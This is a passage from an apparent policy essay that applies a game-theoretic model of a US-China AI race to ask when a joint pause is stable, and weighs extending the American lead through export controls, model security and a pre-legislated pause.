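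Take two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, so that W is 1 and losing is worth nothing. With the paper's low setting for technological uncertainty, a country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as far below losing as winning is above it, and the formulas give one country these payoffs:

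| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| It races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

This is again a trust dilemma, but a harder one. To pause, a country now needs to be about 48 percent sure that its rival will too, compared with 11 percent under the earlier payoffs. A joint pause is stable only if C is above about 1.6, and a country would pause even while its rival raced only if C were above about 8.9. Between those values, the two countries could settle into either a joint pause or a race.

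The result therefore depends on how bad and how likely governments think a catastrophe is. If they put the risk from racing at 5 percent instead of 15 and still expect the same gain in speed, C must exceed 6.8 for a joint pause to hold. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, polls and government AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence is American or British, and two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously yet and believe their position will improve with time.

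The model also treats each country as one person, though the paper acknowledges that politicians pursue their own aims at home. Suppose C is 3 for a country's citizens, but its ruler values victory twice as much as they do because it would bring personal power. For the ruler, a catastrophe is only 1.5 times as bad as victory is good. That is below the threshold of 1.6, so the ruler races, although the citizens would be better off with a pause. Leaders whom voters, courts or their own staff can restrain are more likely to make the choice citizens would make, so weak accountability in either country makes a joint pause harder to keep.

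### When the leader first builds a lead

Another strategy is for the United States to get further ahead and then use the extra time for caution. IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, measures against distillation, and better protection of models from theft. It estimates that, in the best case, these could extend the American lead from eight months to more than two years. American companies could then move compute from automated research to safety work and serving customers without falling behind China.

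If the United States had a two-year lead, it could pause for 18 months and still be six months ahead. Eighteen months would be enough for the law passed in advance, but not for a legislature that needed four years. American courts and voters could also still hold the leading developers accountable throughout the pause.

A lead large enough to allow a long pause is also large enough to let its holder dominate others. At today's doubling time, an eight-month lead amounts to a factor of about 5, and a two-year lead to about 100. A long pause would require whoever held such an advantage to give most of it up voluntarily. Seven of IFP's 23 recommendations are about extending the lead, but none commits anyone to using it to slow down. IFP wants the government to prepare guidelines for a slowdown and decide later whether to use them.

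The lead would also belong to several competing companies. A company might be two years ahead of China but only weeks ahead of another American company, so it could not safely use the national lead to slow down alone. To slow down together, the companies would need a law that bound all of them or an agreement that antitrust law allowed.

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for any American project that aims for a decisive lead. The lead disappears if China can steal the project's research, but if China can't, it may attack the data centers before the project succeeds, perhaps with hackers or conventional weapons. IFP says AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced governments from stealing their models, so theft seems the more likely problem for now.

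Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably reduced the chance of a later agreement, partly because they encourage smuggling. If the Chinese government doesn't know where all the chips in China are, it can't prove that none of them are running a secret project. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a lead changes both sides' choices. Suppose the United States is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries race or both pause, with the other settings as before. It is then willing to pause even while China races if C is above about 1.4. China joins the pause only if C is above about 3.6, because racing is its main chance of catching up. Above 3.6, a joint pause is the only stable outcome, so it is more secure than a joint pause between equals. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the United States pauses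 alone and its chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 percent.

A cautious leading country could thus give a less accountable one a much better chance of taking the lead. To avoid that, it would have to end its slowdown at some point, and its own companies would always have a reason to say that point had come. Congress could set the terms before the lead grew, for example by requiring a pause when AI can do most AI research and letting the pause end early only if independent testers found that Chinese models were within six months of American ones. Companies and presidents would find such a law easier to accept now than when one of them was far ahead.
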